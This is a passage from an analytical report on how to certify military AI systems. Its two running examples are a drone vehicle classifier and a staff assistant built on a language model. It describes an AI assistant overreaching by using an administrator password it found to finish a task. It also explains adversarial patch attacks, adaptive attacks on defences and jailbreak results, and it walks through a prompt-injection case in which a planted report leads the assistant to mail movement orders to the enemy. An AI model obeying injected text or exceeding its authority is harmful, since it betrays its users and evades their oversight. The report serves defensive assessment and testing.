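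Congress has tried to change this. In the fiscal 2023 defence act, it created a presumption that one agency's clearance of an unclassified cloud service is adequate for others. In the fiscal 2025 act, it told the military to write a policy requiring officials to accept security analyses that another part of the military has authorized. Carroll would extend the presumption to whole classes of military systems that meet published critical controls, backed by continuous automated red teaming. The presumption would not apply to nuclear command systems and some other high-risk platforms.

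Her drone swarm case supports that proposal well, since the Army's objections are mostly about format and preference. The two headquarters are a harder case, because an official at the second would be right to refuse to rely on the first one's ATO, even if the refusal looked like more bureaucracy. A presumption would be safer if it applied to evidence about the supplier and the model, and each mission still had to produce its own evidence about tools, documents and users. Carroll's study is qualitative, so it doesn't show how many refusals are sound rather than petty.

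### Controls and behavioural tests

NIST's manual lets assessors examine documents and settings, interview people, or test a safeguard by exercising it and comparing the result with what should happen. The existing process therefore allows behavioural tests of AI, but the guidance written for AI systems relies mostly on examination and interviews.

Version 2 of the Department of Defense guide, issued in July 2025, mainly added a list of controls to consider when assessing AI models. The list is long, and most of its controls, such as disabling old accounts and storing logs, concern the people and computers around the model. The guide's table of threats to AI systems in use has 23 entries, including evasion, injection attacks and extraction of the model. All 23 have the same mitigation, which is to secure the environment through measures such as configuration control, identification, encryption,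 scanning and monitoring. Those measures would hinder somebody who wanted to copy the drone classifier, but they would do very little about a truck with painted panels, because its picture reaches the model through the drone's own camera.

One control on the list, "predictable behavior", comes closer, but it covers only invalid input. NIST's catalogue defines it as behaving in a predictable and documented way when a system receives such input. A picture of a painted truck is valid input because it has the right size and format and comes from an authorized drone.

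The interview questions from Kressel and colleagues cover 100 existing NIST controls that AI may affect, and have fill-in-the-blank model answers. For one control, the assessor asks how the organisation approves access to the chat to reduce direct prompt injection, in which a user types malicious instructions. The model answer is that access "is approved via [method]". An assessor could record a satisfactory answer without entering any malicious instructions. Restricting access also doesn't stop malicious instructions in a report that an authorised officer asks the assistant to summarise.

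The table below sorts some AI-specific items by what an assessor doing only what the guidance asks would check. The items on tool permissions and prompt injection come from Kressel and colleagues, and the others come from the Department of Defense guide.

| Item | What the assessor would ask for | What this checks |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Records of where the model and its data came from | A document |
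| Model integrity | Proof that nobody has altered the model file | A configuration |
| Tool permissions | A list of what each tool may do and how staff grant permissions | A document, or a configuration if the assessor opens the settings |
| Direct prompt injection | The method of approving access to the chat | A document or a configuration |
| Output filtering | A filter on what the system releases | A configuration |
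| Penetration testing | The results of an attempted break-in | Behaviour, though perhaps only that of the surrounding software |
| Model evaluation | Test results in the authorization file | A document about behaviour |

The two sources differ on penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system as an attacker would. The Department of Defense guide recommends it for both AI models and the computers that host them. Kressel and colleagues list it for the network and the software platform, but not for the model or its data. Neither source specifies what breaking into a model would involve, so a tester might reasonably spend the whole time on passwords and servers.

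The last row matters because the authorizing official usually sees behavioural evidence as a report, whose value depends on who ran the test, which version of the model they tested, and whether they were trying to make it fail. The guide requires teams to test the model after securing it and again after fixing the host system. If a conventional scan turns up a "high" or "critical" flaw, administrators must keep working on it, and if they can't fix it, the official must either refuse authorization or justify going ahead. The guide sets no such threshold for the model's performance and leaves the matter to the department's AI office and the system's owner.

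Scans also look for known software flaws, so a clean scan is compatible with a classifier that any painted roof can fool.

NIST is working on guidance that might close some of these gaps. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) described a plan to publish control overlays, which adapt the standard catalogue to a particular kind of system, for generative models, predictive models and agents. In January 2026, NIST circulated a discussion draft of the overlay for using and fine-tuning predictive AI, the category that includes the drone classifier (NIST, 2026). That month, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (NIST, 2025), listed no finished overlay. By August, NIST had renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems but still described the overlays as future work.

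NIST has also published a preliminary draft of a broader document, the Cyber AI Profile. According to the National Law Review's summary, the draft advises organisations to update their inventories, add AI threats to their risk assessments, check where data came from and keep people involved in AI-assisted actions. The overlays would supply the implementation details. A headquarters could follow all of that advice without learning how often its assistant obeys hidden instructions.

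Daniel Corbin, a technical director in the Marine Corps, said at a conference in February 2026 that his team was treating AI like traditional IT during security certification while it worked out the most secure approach. MeriTalk (2026), which reported the remark, noted continuing concerns about weaknesses specific to AI, such as manipulation of a model after deployment. Corbin was describing only his own team, so other parts of the Pentagon may certify AI differently. At the same event, Robert Keisler, who directs data science and AI at a Navy research centre, urged the Pentagon to set measures of effectiveness and performance before it approves uses of AI.

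### Testing in realistic conditions

Operational testing includes the soldiers, weather and enemy that a laboratory test of behaviour leaves out. The Department of Defense guide says that a trustworthy supply chain can deal with most threats that arise when the military buys AI, but that testing in an "operationally representative" environment is needed to make sure. That environment may combine real forces, people in simulators and wholly simulated forces. The guide leaves the method to other Pentagon publications, including DoD Manual 5000.101 of December 2024, which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

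An operational test of the drone classifier might fly it over trucks that another unit has spent a week trying to disguise. For the staff assistant, testers could plant hostile documents in the database during an exercise and watch what tired officers do with the results. This could expose a failure that examining the model and its settings would miss, such as officers no longer reading drafts after the first hundred and approving whatever the assistant writes.

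The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 makes this kind of test harder to fit in. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy lists ATOs, testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate. A primary criterion for future purchases is now the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory testing requirements, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication.

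The board can't waive operational testing for major weapons, because federal law requires it before full production. A language model that the military buys as a service probably wouldn't come under that law, and the tests that matter most for the staff assistant may be the easiest to waive. The 30-day target also conflicts with component certification, because a Common Criteria evaluation usually takes months. The laboratory might finish evaluating a model after the military had already replaced it.

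### How strong an attacker

Almost any system will fail against an attacker with enough time and money, so a useful certificate would state how strong an attacker the testers assumed. To rate this, evaluators using the Common Criteria give each attack that might succeed points for the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment it needs, and for the difficulty of getting access. A higher total means the attack is harder to carry out.

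An evaluator applying version 3.1 of this method to the painted truck might produce the following scores. The first column of points applies if the enemy can design the panels by practising on a similar public model. The second applies if the panels work only when the enemy has the classifier's own weights, which the maker lets only a few people see.

| Factor | Public model is enough | Secret weights needed |
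|---|---|---|
| Time: up to two weeks | 2 | 2 |
| Skill: expert | 6 | 6 |
| Inside knowledge | 0 | 11 |
| Access: easy | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment: standard | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 20 |

A total of 9 or less means an attacker of "basic" strength could succeed. Totals of 10 to 13 require "enhanced-basic" strength, 14 to 19 "moderate" and 20 to 24 "high". If this is the easiest attack on the classifier, the classifier fails even the lowest grade in the first case and resists attackers of up to moderate strength in the second.

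Common Criteria certificates have traditionally expressed the result as an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. At levels 1 to 3, evaluators search for weaknesses that a basic attacker could exploit. Level 4 assumes an enhanced-basic attacker, level 5 a moderate one, and levels 6 and 7 a high one. The higher levels also require more design documents and more rigorous development. The American branch of the scheme has largely replaced these levels with detailed requirements for each type of product, so that different laboratories check the same things.

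Grading of this kind would suit AI because the evaluator has to write down a threat model. It would also show how much the classifier's robustness depends on keeping the weights secret. If somebody published the weights, the score in the second column would drop from 20 to 9, although the classifier would be the same. Evaluators will overstate the classifier's strength if they overlook an easier attack, and attack methods for AI have had far less time to mature than those for smart cards.

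### An assurance case for the drone classifier

An assurance case is a written argument that combines these different kinds of evidence to support a specific claim about a system and that states its assumptions. It has to explain why the system's safeguards are enough, whereas a checklist only shows which ones exist. Safety engineers have used the format for decades, and Britain has required a version of it from operators of offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s.

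A claim about the drone classifier could be that, in daylight and from heights of 500 to 1,500 metres, an enemy who alters only the outside of a military truck can't make the classifier report it as civilian on more than one pass in twenty. This claim is much narrower than "the classifier is robust", and a tester could prove it wrong.

The threat model describes an enemy who wants trucks to pass as civilian traffic. The enemy can paint the trucks or fix panels to them, knows roughly what kind of AI model the drone carries, and can practise on similar public models. They can't touch the drone, its network, or the model's training data or weights.

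Suppose the maker then hires outside testers and gives them the classifier's weights. They spend two months designing panels on a computer, build the thirty most promising designs, fix them to real trucks and fly the drone over each truck 200 times. The most successful design fools the classifier on four passes, or 2 per cent. The next section covers how far such a sample can be trusted. The testers also compare the model file on the drone with the one they attacked and find them identical. Finally, they review the maker's records of where the training pictures came from and who could change the labels.

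The argument that connects this evidence to the claim is that the testers knew more about the classifier than the enemy would. If they couldn't beat the limit with the weights in hand, an enemy without the weights should do no better. Several assumptions support that step:

- The enemy's trucks, roads and landscape resemble those in the trial.
- The drone's camera and model stay the same.
- The enemy has no more skill or time than the testers had.
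- Nobody planted a backdoor during training.

An assessor can confirm the camera and the model by inspecting the drone, but has to rely on the maker's records for the assumption about backdoors. Kressel and colleagues warn that poisoning may go undetected even with vigilant monitoring and testing. If the model does have a backdoor, thirty designs aimed at other weaknesses would probably not include its trigger.

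Even if every assumption holds, one objection would defeat the case. The claim covers every design the enemy might try, but the testers tried only thirty. Their failure to find a working design is good evidence only if their search was likely to find one had it existed, and that is doubtful. Some defences make a classifier's weaknesses harder to find without removing them. A new search method might then produce a panel that fools the classifier on half its passes, and a single such panel would make the claim false.

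The maker could instead claim only that expert testers, given the weights and two months, failed to find a design that beat the limit. The evidence would support that claim directly, but the authorizing official would then have to judge whether the enemy is likely to search harder or better than the testers.

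## Testing robustness to altered inputs

A company selling the drone classifier would probably quote its accuracy, the share of ordinary test pictures it labels correctly. Two other properties matter on operations. Robustness to natural change is how accurate the classifier remains when rain, a worn camera or unfamiliar terrain alters its pictures. Adversarial robustness is how accurate it remains when somebody alters them to cause a mistake. A model can do well on one of the three and badly on the others.

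### Accurate, weatherproof and easy to fool

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) measured all three on software that finds cars in aerial images. One experiment used 541 images from a drone moving over a crowded car park. The attacker could put a single patch on a car's roof to hide the car. The score was the detector's average confidence that a car was present wherever there really was one. A detector usually reports a car only when its confidence is above 0.50.

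The researchers compared three detectors. The first was trained only on other aerial pictures. The second was also trained on labelled pictures from the site, some with artificial snow, rain or fog. The third used the researchers' own defence, ARMOR, which blacks out the background of training pictures and puts patches of random pixels on the cars, so that the detector learns to rely on the car itself.

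| What was on the roof | Other aerial pictures only | Local and weather training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| A patch of random pixels | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| A patch designed against the first detector | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| A patch designed against the detector under test | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

The second detector scored best on ordinary pictures and a random patch barely affected it, but a patch designed against it lowered its average confidence below the usual threshold.

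Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the weather training at another site, a street with a fixed camera. The training raised the detector's confidence from 0.89 to 0.96 on ordinary pictures, and from 0.18 to 0.36 on cars with a patch designed for a different detector. When the patch was designed for the detector itself, confidence rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. Weather training is therefore worth having but does almost nothing against an enemy who has studied the model.

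A detector that resists attacks better can still do worse on blurred images. When motion blurred the street pictures, ARMOR's confidence on cars without a patch was 0.65, while the detector with ordinary local training stayed at 0.95. A buyer who compared only the attack scores would choose ARMOR, which might then perform worse than the other detector on a fast drone.

The white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that tests in normal conditions provide no evidence of how a model behaves once an adversary is active, and that a certification argument based on them no longer holds at that point. The car park results support this, since a buyer who saw only the second detector's first two scores would have had no warning of the last one.

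### Robustness as a formal property

To a computer, a colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel. Call the picture x, the classifier f, and the attacker's alteration δ, which is another list of numbers to add to the first. Let Δ be the set of alterations that the attacker is allowed to make. The classifier is robust at x if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in Δ.

In words, no allowed alteration changes the answer. An adversarial example is an x + δ that breaks this rule.

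The definition is incomplete until someone specifies Δ. Researchers often let the attacker change every number in the picture by a small amount, such as 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Another common choice limits the distance between the old and new pictures, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a painted panel, Δ would contain any printable change confined to one small area. A classifier may be robust for one of these sets and fail completely for another.

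A classifier that called every vehicle a bus would be perfectly robust by this definition. Researchers therefore usually report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the classifier gives the right answer under every allowed alteration. There are too many possible alterations to check one by one. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 colour values with 256 possible settings each, so the number of different patches has 2,890 digits. A tester can either search for an alteration that causes a wrong answer or try to prove that none exists.

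### Testing by attack

A tester who has the model weights can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The tester changes each pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the error, undoes any change that Δ forbids, and repeats this many times. If the search finds an adversarial example, the classifier is not robust for that picture. If it finds none, either the classifier is robust for that picture or the search missed an adversarial example. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack may show that the true figure is lower.

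A defence can hinder the search for altered inputs that fool a classifier without making the classifier more robust. For example, compressing each picture before classifying it makes the effect of a small pixel change hard to calculate. A tester whose standard attack fails for this reason reports that the defence works, although an attacker who allowed for the compression could still fool the classifier.

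Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. If the maker then changes the defence, the tester has to design a new attack.

They also recommend judging each picture by the attack that works best on it, instead of averaging the results for each attack separately. Suppose one attack fools the drone classifier on every morning picture and another on every afternoon picture. Each attack alone leaves the classifier 50 per cent accurate, but an enemy who picks the right attack for each picture reduces its accuracy to zero.

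Adaptive attacks are hard to do well, even for specialists. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. The inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but these were incomplete. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers cannot automate adaptive attacks.

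That conclusion may not last. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) presents a benchmark of whether language models can write attacks that break published image defences without human help, and describes the task as hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025. If language models become good at it, both assessors and enemies will be able to search for attacks more thoroughly on the same budget.

Wang and colleagues show how much a test result depends on the tester's persistence. On the street pictures, their first adaptive attack left ARMOR with an average confidence of 0.62. They then varied the attack in five ways and got scores between 0.48 and 0.66. The lowest came from starting the search with a random patch instead of one that had worked on another detector. An assessor who stopped after the first attack would have reported an average well above the detection threshold, although a later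 attack brought it below.

The other defences in the same experiment scored between 0.14 and 0.30, and even those scores may be too high for some of them, because the team tested three types of defence with a patch designed against the underlying detector instead of designing a new one for each.

### What the public rankings show

Researchers can compare defended classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every entry with the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack. An early edition of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, with entries up to late 2020, used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. An ordinary classifier got 94.78 per cent of the unaltered pictures right, but none when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Under the same attacks, four published defences scored below 2 per cent,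 and the best entry reached 65.87 per cent.

The scores have since improved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a review of the rankings, lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 93.6 per cent on unaltered pictures and 75.28 per cent under attack. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best model scores 78.80 per cent on unaltered pictures and 62.12 per cent when the attacker may change each value by up to 4 steps. It therefore fails on more than a third of these photographs under alterations that most people would barely see. The newest model in the rankings dates from 2024.

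Making a model robust to altered inputs also reduces its accuracy on unaltered ones. Bunzel compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a closely related design and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. He had to use a related design for about half of the models overall, but for none of those on ImageNet. With a similar loss, the drone classifier would misidentify more vehicles on ordinary flights but fewer when an enemy has tampered with the scene. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy attempts such tampering.

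Assessors should be careful about using these figures. According to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), the entries differ widely in size, training budget and use of computer-generated training pictures, and very large sets of such pictures can make robustness look better than it is. RobustBench leaves out adaptive attacks because they take too long and cannot be standardised, so it restricts which kinds of model may enter. A system with an unusual defence would therefore need an adaptive test whatever its score under AutoAttack. The rankings also measure robustness to faint changes spread across a whole picture, not to a large change in one place, such as a painted panel.

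### Proof by adding noise

A proof of robustness would end the contest between defences and attacks, at least for the alterations it covers. The best-known way to get one for a large image classifier is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the method's exact guarantee.

The method turns an existing classifier into a new one. It makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The original classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no alteration smaller than the distance R can change the answer, where

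R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 0.99 into about 2.33 and 0.01 into about −2.33.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 99 per cent of noisy copies of a picture "military truck" and the other 1 per cent "bus". Then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

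The proof works because the noisy copies of the original and altered pictures overlap. If the alteration is small, many copies could have come from either picture, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the classifier for which the vote would change most. In the example, an alteration of distance 1 could reduce the truck's share of the vote from 99 per cent to 63 per cent at worst. The guarantee ends at a distance of 1.16, where the truck's share could fall to 50 per cent.

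An enemy could stick a coloured patch on the truck that covers 20 by 20 pixels of the picture and changes each of the 1,200 colour values there by 0.5. This moves the picture by the square root of 1,200 × 0.5², or about 17.3, which is roughly fifteen times the radius, so the proof is valid but does not cover a sticker like this. Even turning one pixel from black to white moves the picture by 1.73, which is also more than the radius.

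More noise would enlarge the radius, but the noise needed to reach 17.3 would make the truck unrecognisable. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of four times σ takes about 100,000 noisy copies, even if every copy gets the same label. With that many copies, a radius of 17.3 would require a σ of about 4.3, more than four times the whole range from black to white.

The formula provably cannot guarantee robustness beyond R. For any larger alteration, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer. The classifier being tested may still give the same answer, but its vote shares can't guarantee that.

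Their results on ImageNet show how quickly the guarantee weakens with distance:

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each certificate applies to one picture, because the vote shares differ from picture to picture. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture, which took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. The smoothed classifier can give an answer from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds, but without a certified radius. With so few copies, it may abstain when the vote is close, and an attacker could deliberately cause it to abstain. If a drone repeatedly fails to identify a truck, that may help the enemy nearly as much as labeling the truck a bus.

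*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how later researchers adapted smoothing to regions of other shapes. The guarantees still apply only within the certified region. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions a "Shadow Attack" against certified defences. The attack does not contradict the mathematical guarantee, because its alterations exceed the certified distance, but they still look natural to a person.

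Smoothing did badly against roof patches, even when the patch was not designed to fool the detector. In the street experiment by Wang and colleagues, a patch of random pixels lowered the smoothed detector's confidence from 0.91 to 0.46. They also report that ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, fails when the patches are large or there are several of them.

### How many trials are enough

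Without a proof, the assessor has to rely on trials, and a long run without failures is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the classifier fails on a fraction p of the pictures it will process, and a tester draws n of those pictures independently. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 per cent and the tester sees no failures, the tester can reject p as too high with 95 per cent confidence.

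If n trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate p that the tester can't reject at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. With no failures in 300 trials, the tester can claim a failure rate below about 1 per cent. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

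A few failures make the calculation slightly harder, as in the invented trial of the drone classifier. The claim was that no panel would work on more than one pass in twenty, and the most effective of thirty designs worked on 4 passes out of 200. For one design chosen in advance, that result supports a true rate below about 4.5 per cent, just under the 5 per cent limit. But the testers tried thirty designs, and any of them might have scored low by luck. To be 95 per cent confident about all thirty together, the testers would have to allow for a true rate of nearly 7 per cent in a design that worked four times. The trial therefore does not establish the claim, although more passes could.

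The passes must also be independent. If the drone made all 200 on one bright afternoon, the trees, shadows and camera settings were much the same each time, so the testers learned little about how it would perform in other conditions, such as those in February.

An enemy causes a deeper problem, which no number of random trials can solve. The 3/n rule assumes that the tester's pictures are drawn in the same way as those the classifier will meet in use, but an enemy looks for the worst case and uses it every time. Suppose one panel design in a billion fools the classifier. A tester who tries 30,000 random designs will almost certainly see no failures and may justifiably claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. An enemy who finds the bad design by calculation can paint it on every truck, and the failure rate on those trucks may then be close to 100 per cent. The car park experiment showed the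 same pattern on a small scale, with confidence of 0.93 for random patches and 0.43 for the designed one.

Cohen and colleagues can use the same kind of statistics in their proof because the defender generates the noise. The attacker chooses the picture but not the random numbers the defender adds to it. In a field trial of painted trucks, by contrast, the enemy controls the part that varies.

### Patches on real objects

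Stickers on road signs had already shown that attacks that alter an AI system's inputs can work in the physical world. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, cited a stop sign misread as a 45 mph speed limit sign when it launched a research programme on such attacks.

Wang and colleagues printed the patch they had designed against their undefended detector and fixed it to the roofs of real cars. The undefended detector's confidence fell to 0.01, while the detector with local and weather training scored 0.38 and ARMOR scored 0.75. With the same patch added digitally, the two defended detectors had scored 0.36 and 0.73 respectively, so the digital test predicted their physical results well. This is encouraging for assessors, who can run digital tests far more cheaply, but the result comes from one street and a patch designed to survive printing and changes of angle and light.

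Other experiments suggest that patch defences work poorly on images unlike those they were trained on. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested two defences that look for a patch in the image. Both worked well on the photo collection used to train them. On high-resolution driving images, one defence's score for finding patches fell by about half. The other often missed the patch or found only a corner of it, and sometimes blacked out a building behind a pedestrian instead.

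Natural changes and deliberate attacks can also occur together. The defence in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) gathers further views of an object before identifying it, much as a drone might circle a truck. It performed worse when a patch was combined with an unfamiliar object, such as a bitten apple. A military equivalent might be a painted truck with a crumpled bonnet. An assessor who tested painted trucks and damaged trucks only separately would miss this weakness.

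### GARD and SABER

The Pentagon has paid for two research programmes on this problem. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began in 2019 and aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack. DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's results, including Armory, a virtual testbed for repeatable trials of defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. The APRICOT dataset lets researchers study how well physical patches work in the real world. Google contributed sample defences, each built on a common approach, so that people could learn to break them.

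These tools are useful to an assessor, within limits. Armory lets researchers test their defences against known attacks (DARPA, 2021). A model that passes has resisted only those attacks, and an adaptive attacker would write a new one. GARD's seventh evaluation was also not fully realistic, because it added patches to finished images by computer, as *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) explains. The paper's researchers instead rebuilt the scenes in a driving simulator and placed the patches in them before the simulator produced the images.

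DARPA's GARD programme was winding down by 2024. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, warned that a sticker might make software mistake a tank for a school bus. He said GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of the tools. The article includes no figures for how well the defences performed.

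The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is about testing. DARPA's *SABER* notes that much earlier work concerned natural changes in a model's surroundings. It adds that researchers have mostly demonstrated deliberate attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model, so the results may not show what would happen in the field. Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, told potential contractors in his presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that operational red teaming of AI did not exist, and that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. If that is still so, a law requiring outside tests would face a shortage of people recognised as qualified to carry them out.

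SABER's red team is to attack two existing systems in realistic surroundings, combining physical tricks, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare. The team tries to slow down a driverless ground vehicle and to stop an autonomous multirotor drone from completing a reconnaissance or strike mission. The exercise for each system lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9.

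Bastian scores the red team with the formula R = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C), where R now stands for effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, rescaled so that they can be added to P, and the weights θ sum to one. The programme's targets are for R to rise by 10, 20 and then 40 per cent above its value in the first experiment.

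Suppose the vehicle averages 20 km/h undisturbed and 10 km/h under attack, so that P is 0.5. If T is 0.4, C is 0.3 and the weights are equal, R is 2.5. A new attack that cuts the speed to 4 km/h at the same time and cost raises R to 3.3, a gain of a third. An attack that still leaves the vehicle at 10 km/h but is quicker and cheaper, with T at 0.25 and C at 0.15, produces the same gain. The formula is a reasonable way to tell whether a red team is improving, but a certificate would need the three numbers separately, because the authorizing official wants to know how slow the vehicle gets and how much time and cost the attack requires of the enemy.

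Contractors are still joining the programme. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February 2026, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. Neither DARPA nor its contractors appear to have published results from the exercises. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that the programme excludes language models, so it will provide little evidence about prompt injection against the staff assistant.

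### What a robustness certificate should state

A robustness certificate should state which alterations the testers allowed, what the attacker knew, how hard the testers searched, and in what conditions the result holds. The street experiment by Wang and colleagues contains enough detail to fill in such a certificate for the detector with ARMOR:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Allowed alterations | One patch on the roof of a car, with the car and patch fully visible |
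| Attacker's knowledge | The detector's weights and the way the defence works |
| Test effort | Six versions of an adaptive attack, all by the team that invented the defence |
| Operating conditions | One fixed camera over one street, with 63 test images from the same video as the training images |
| Result | Average confidence between 0.48 and 0.66, depending on the attack |

Each entry gives the official information that the result alone would not. The test effort is modest, and the inventors of a defence have less reason than others to look for its failures. The operating conditions exclude a moving drone, and the same detector's trouble with motion blur suggests that this is a serious omission. An average also doesn't show which individual cars the detector missed, so the official might also ask for the share of cars above the threshold.

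The certificate should list the attacks the testers considered but left out. Wang and colleagues also tried patches laid on the ground around a parked car, and ARMOR held up well, with a confidence of 0.78. But they used an existing set of patches, because designing new ones against ARMOR would have taken more than 600 times as much computation as designing a roof patch. The certificate should therefore record that ARMOR resisted ground patches designed for another detector, and that nobody has tested it against ground patches designed to defeat it. A hostile army with a large computing budget might be willing to design them.

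## Testing resistance to hostile instructions and unauthorised actions

Unlike the drone classifier, which can only give an enemy a wrong label, the staff assistant can send messages and run other software with an officer's access rights. An enemy who fools it may get it to do either, so testers have to record what the assistant does as well as what it writes.

### Why a model obeys what it reads

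A language model processes text as one long sequence of short pieces called tokens. In the staff assistant, the sequence starts with standing instructions from the firm that set it up. The officer's request follows, then any reports the search tool has found and the results of earlier tool calls. The model calculates which token should come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Every token already in the sequence can affect that calculation, no matter who wrote it.

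Developers insert markers to show where each part of a model's input begins, and they train the model to give priority to the developer's and the user's instructions. But the markers are also just tokens, and the model learned that order of priority from examples, so it may not follow it when it reads text unlike anything in its training. Unlike an operating system, which can refuse outright to run a file that lacks permission, a language model has no such check on the sentences it reads.

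The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the US government. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, treats agent hijacking as the latest form of an old weakness, in which a system does not clearly separate its own instructions from outside data. Web programmers met an earlier form when visitors typed database commands into boxes meant for their names, and the database carried them out. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. That is harder to do with an AI staff assistant, which has to understand the reports it reads. Military reports are also full of legitimate instructions, which a filter that removed every command would delete.

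### From a captured report to an outgoing message

Suppose an officer asks the assistant to summarise the week's reports about a river crossing and send the summary to the brigade staff. The enemy planted one of those reports.

The search tool retrieves the document because it is about the crossing. The software around the model copies the document's text into the model's input, next to the officer's request. The model treats one passage as part of its task and generates a request to send the latest movement orders to a liaison office whose mail the enemy can read. The software checks that the request has the right format and comes from an assistant acting for an officer who is authorised to see those orders. Both checks pass, so the software sends the orders. The officer gets a sensible summary that doesn't mention the message to the liaison office.

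Every access control in this case worked. The document was in the right database, the officer had the right clearance, and the assistant had permission to send mail. An assessor could catch the failure by checking the log of tool calls, but not by reading the summary.

### Hijacking, jailbreaks and overreach

The same message could have left the headquarters for other reasons, and each calls for a different test.

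| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | An outsider's text makes the agent act against its user's wishes | A captured report causes the assistant to send out movement orders |
| Jailbreak | The user talks the agent out of its rules | A clerk persuades the assistant to describe a operation the clerk has no need to know about |
| Overreach | The agent exceeds its authority while doing a legitimate task, with nobody attacking it | The assistant uses an administrator's password it has found, to finish a summary on time |

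Hijacking by prompt injection works against the intentions of the model's user, while a jailbreak works against those of its designer, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Section 1512 of the defence act names both attacks. Overreach involves no attacker, so a security policy built around a list of attacks could easily leave it out.

Jailbreaks have become harder to find. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), reports results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. They needed several hours for a later generation of models, but still got past every system they tested. Those hours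 of expert work may overstate the effort an attacker needs, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

On a classified network, a jailbreak is partly a familiar insider problem. The users are known, their sessions can be logged, and the database can block the assistant from opening any file the user isn't allowed to open. These controls are less effective at containing hijacking, because the enemy doesn't need an account and the assistant is using the access rights of an officer who has done nothing wrong.

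### What the hijacking tests found

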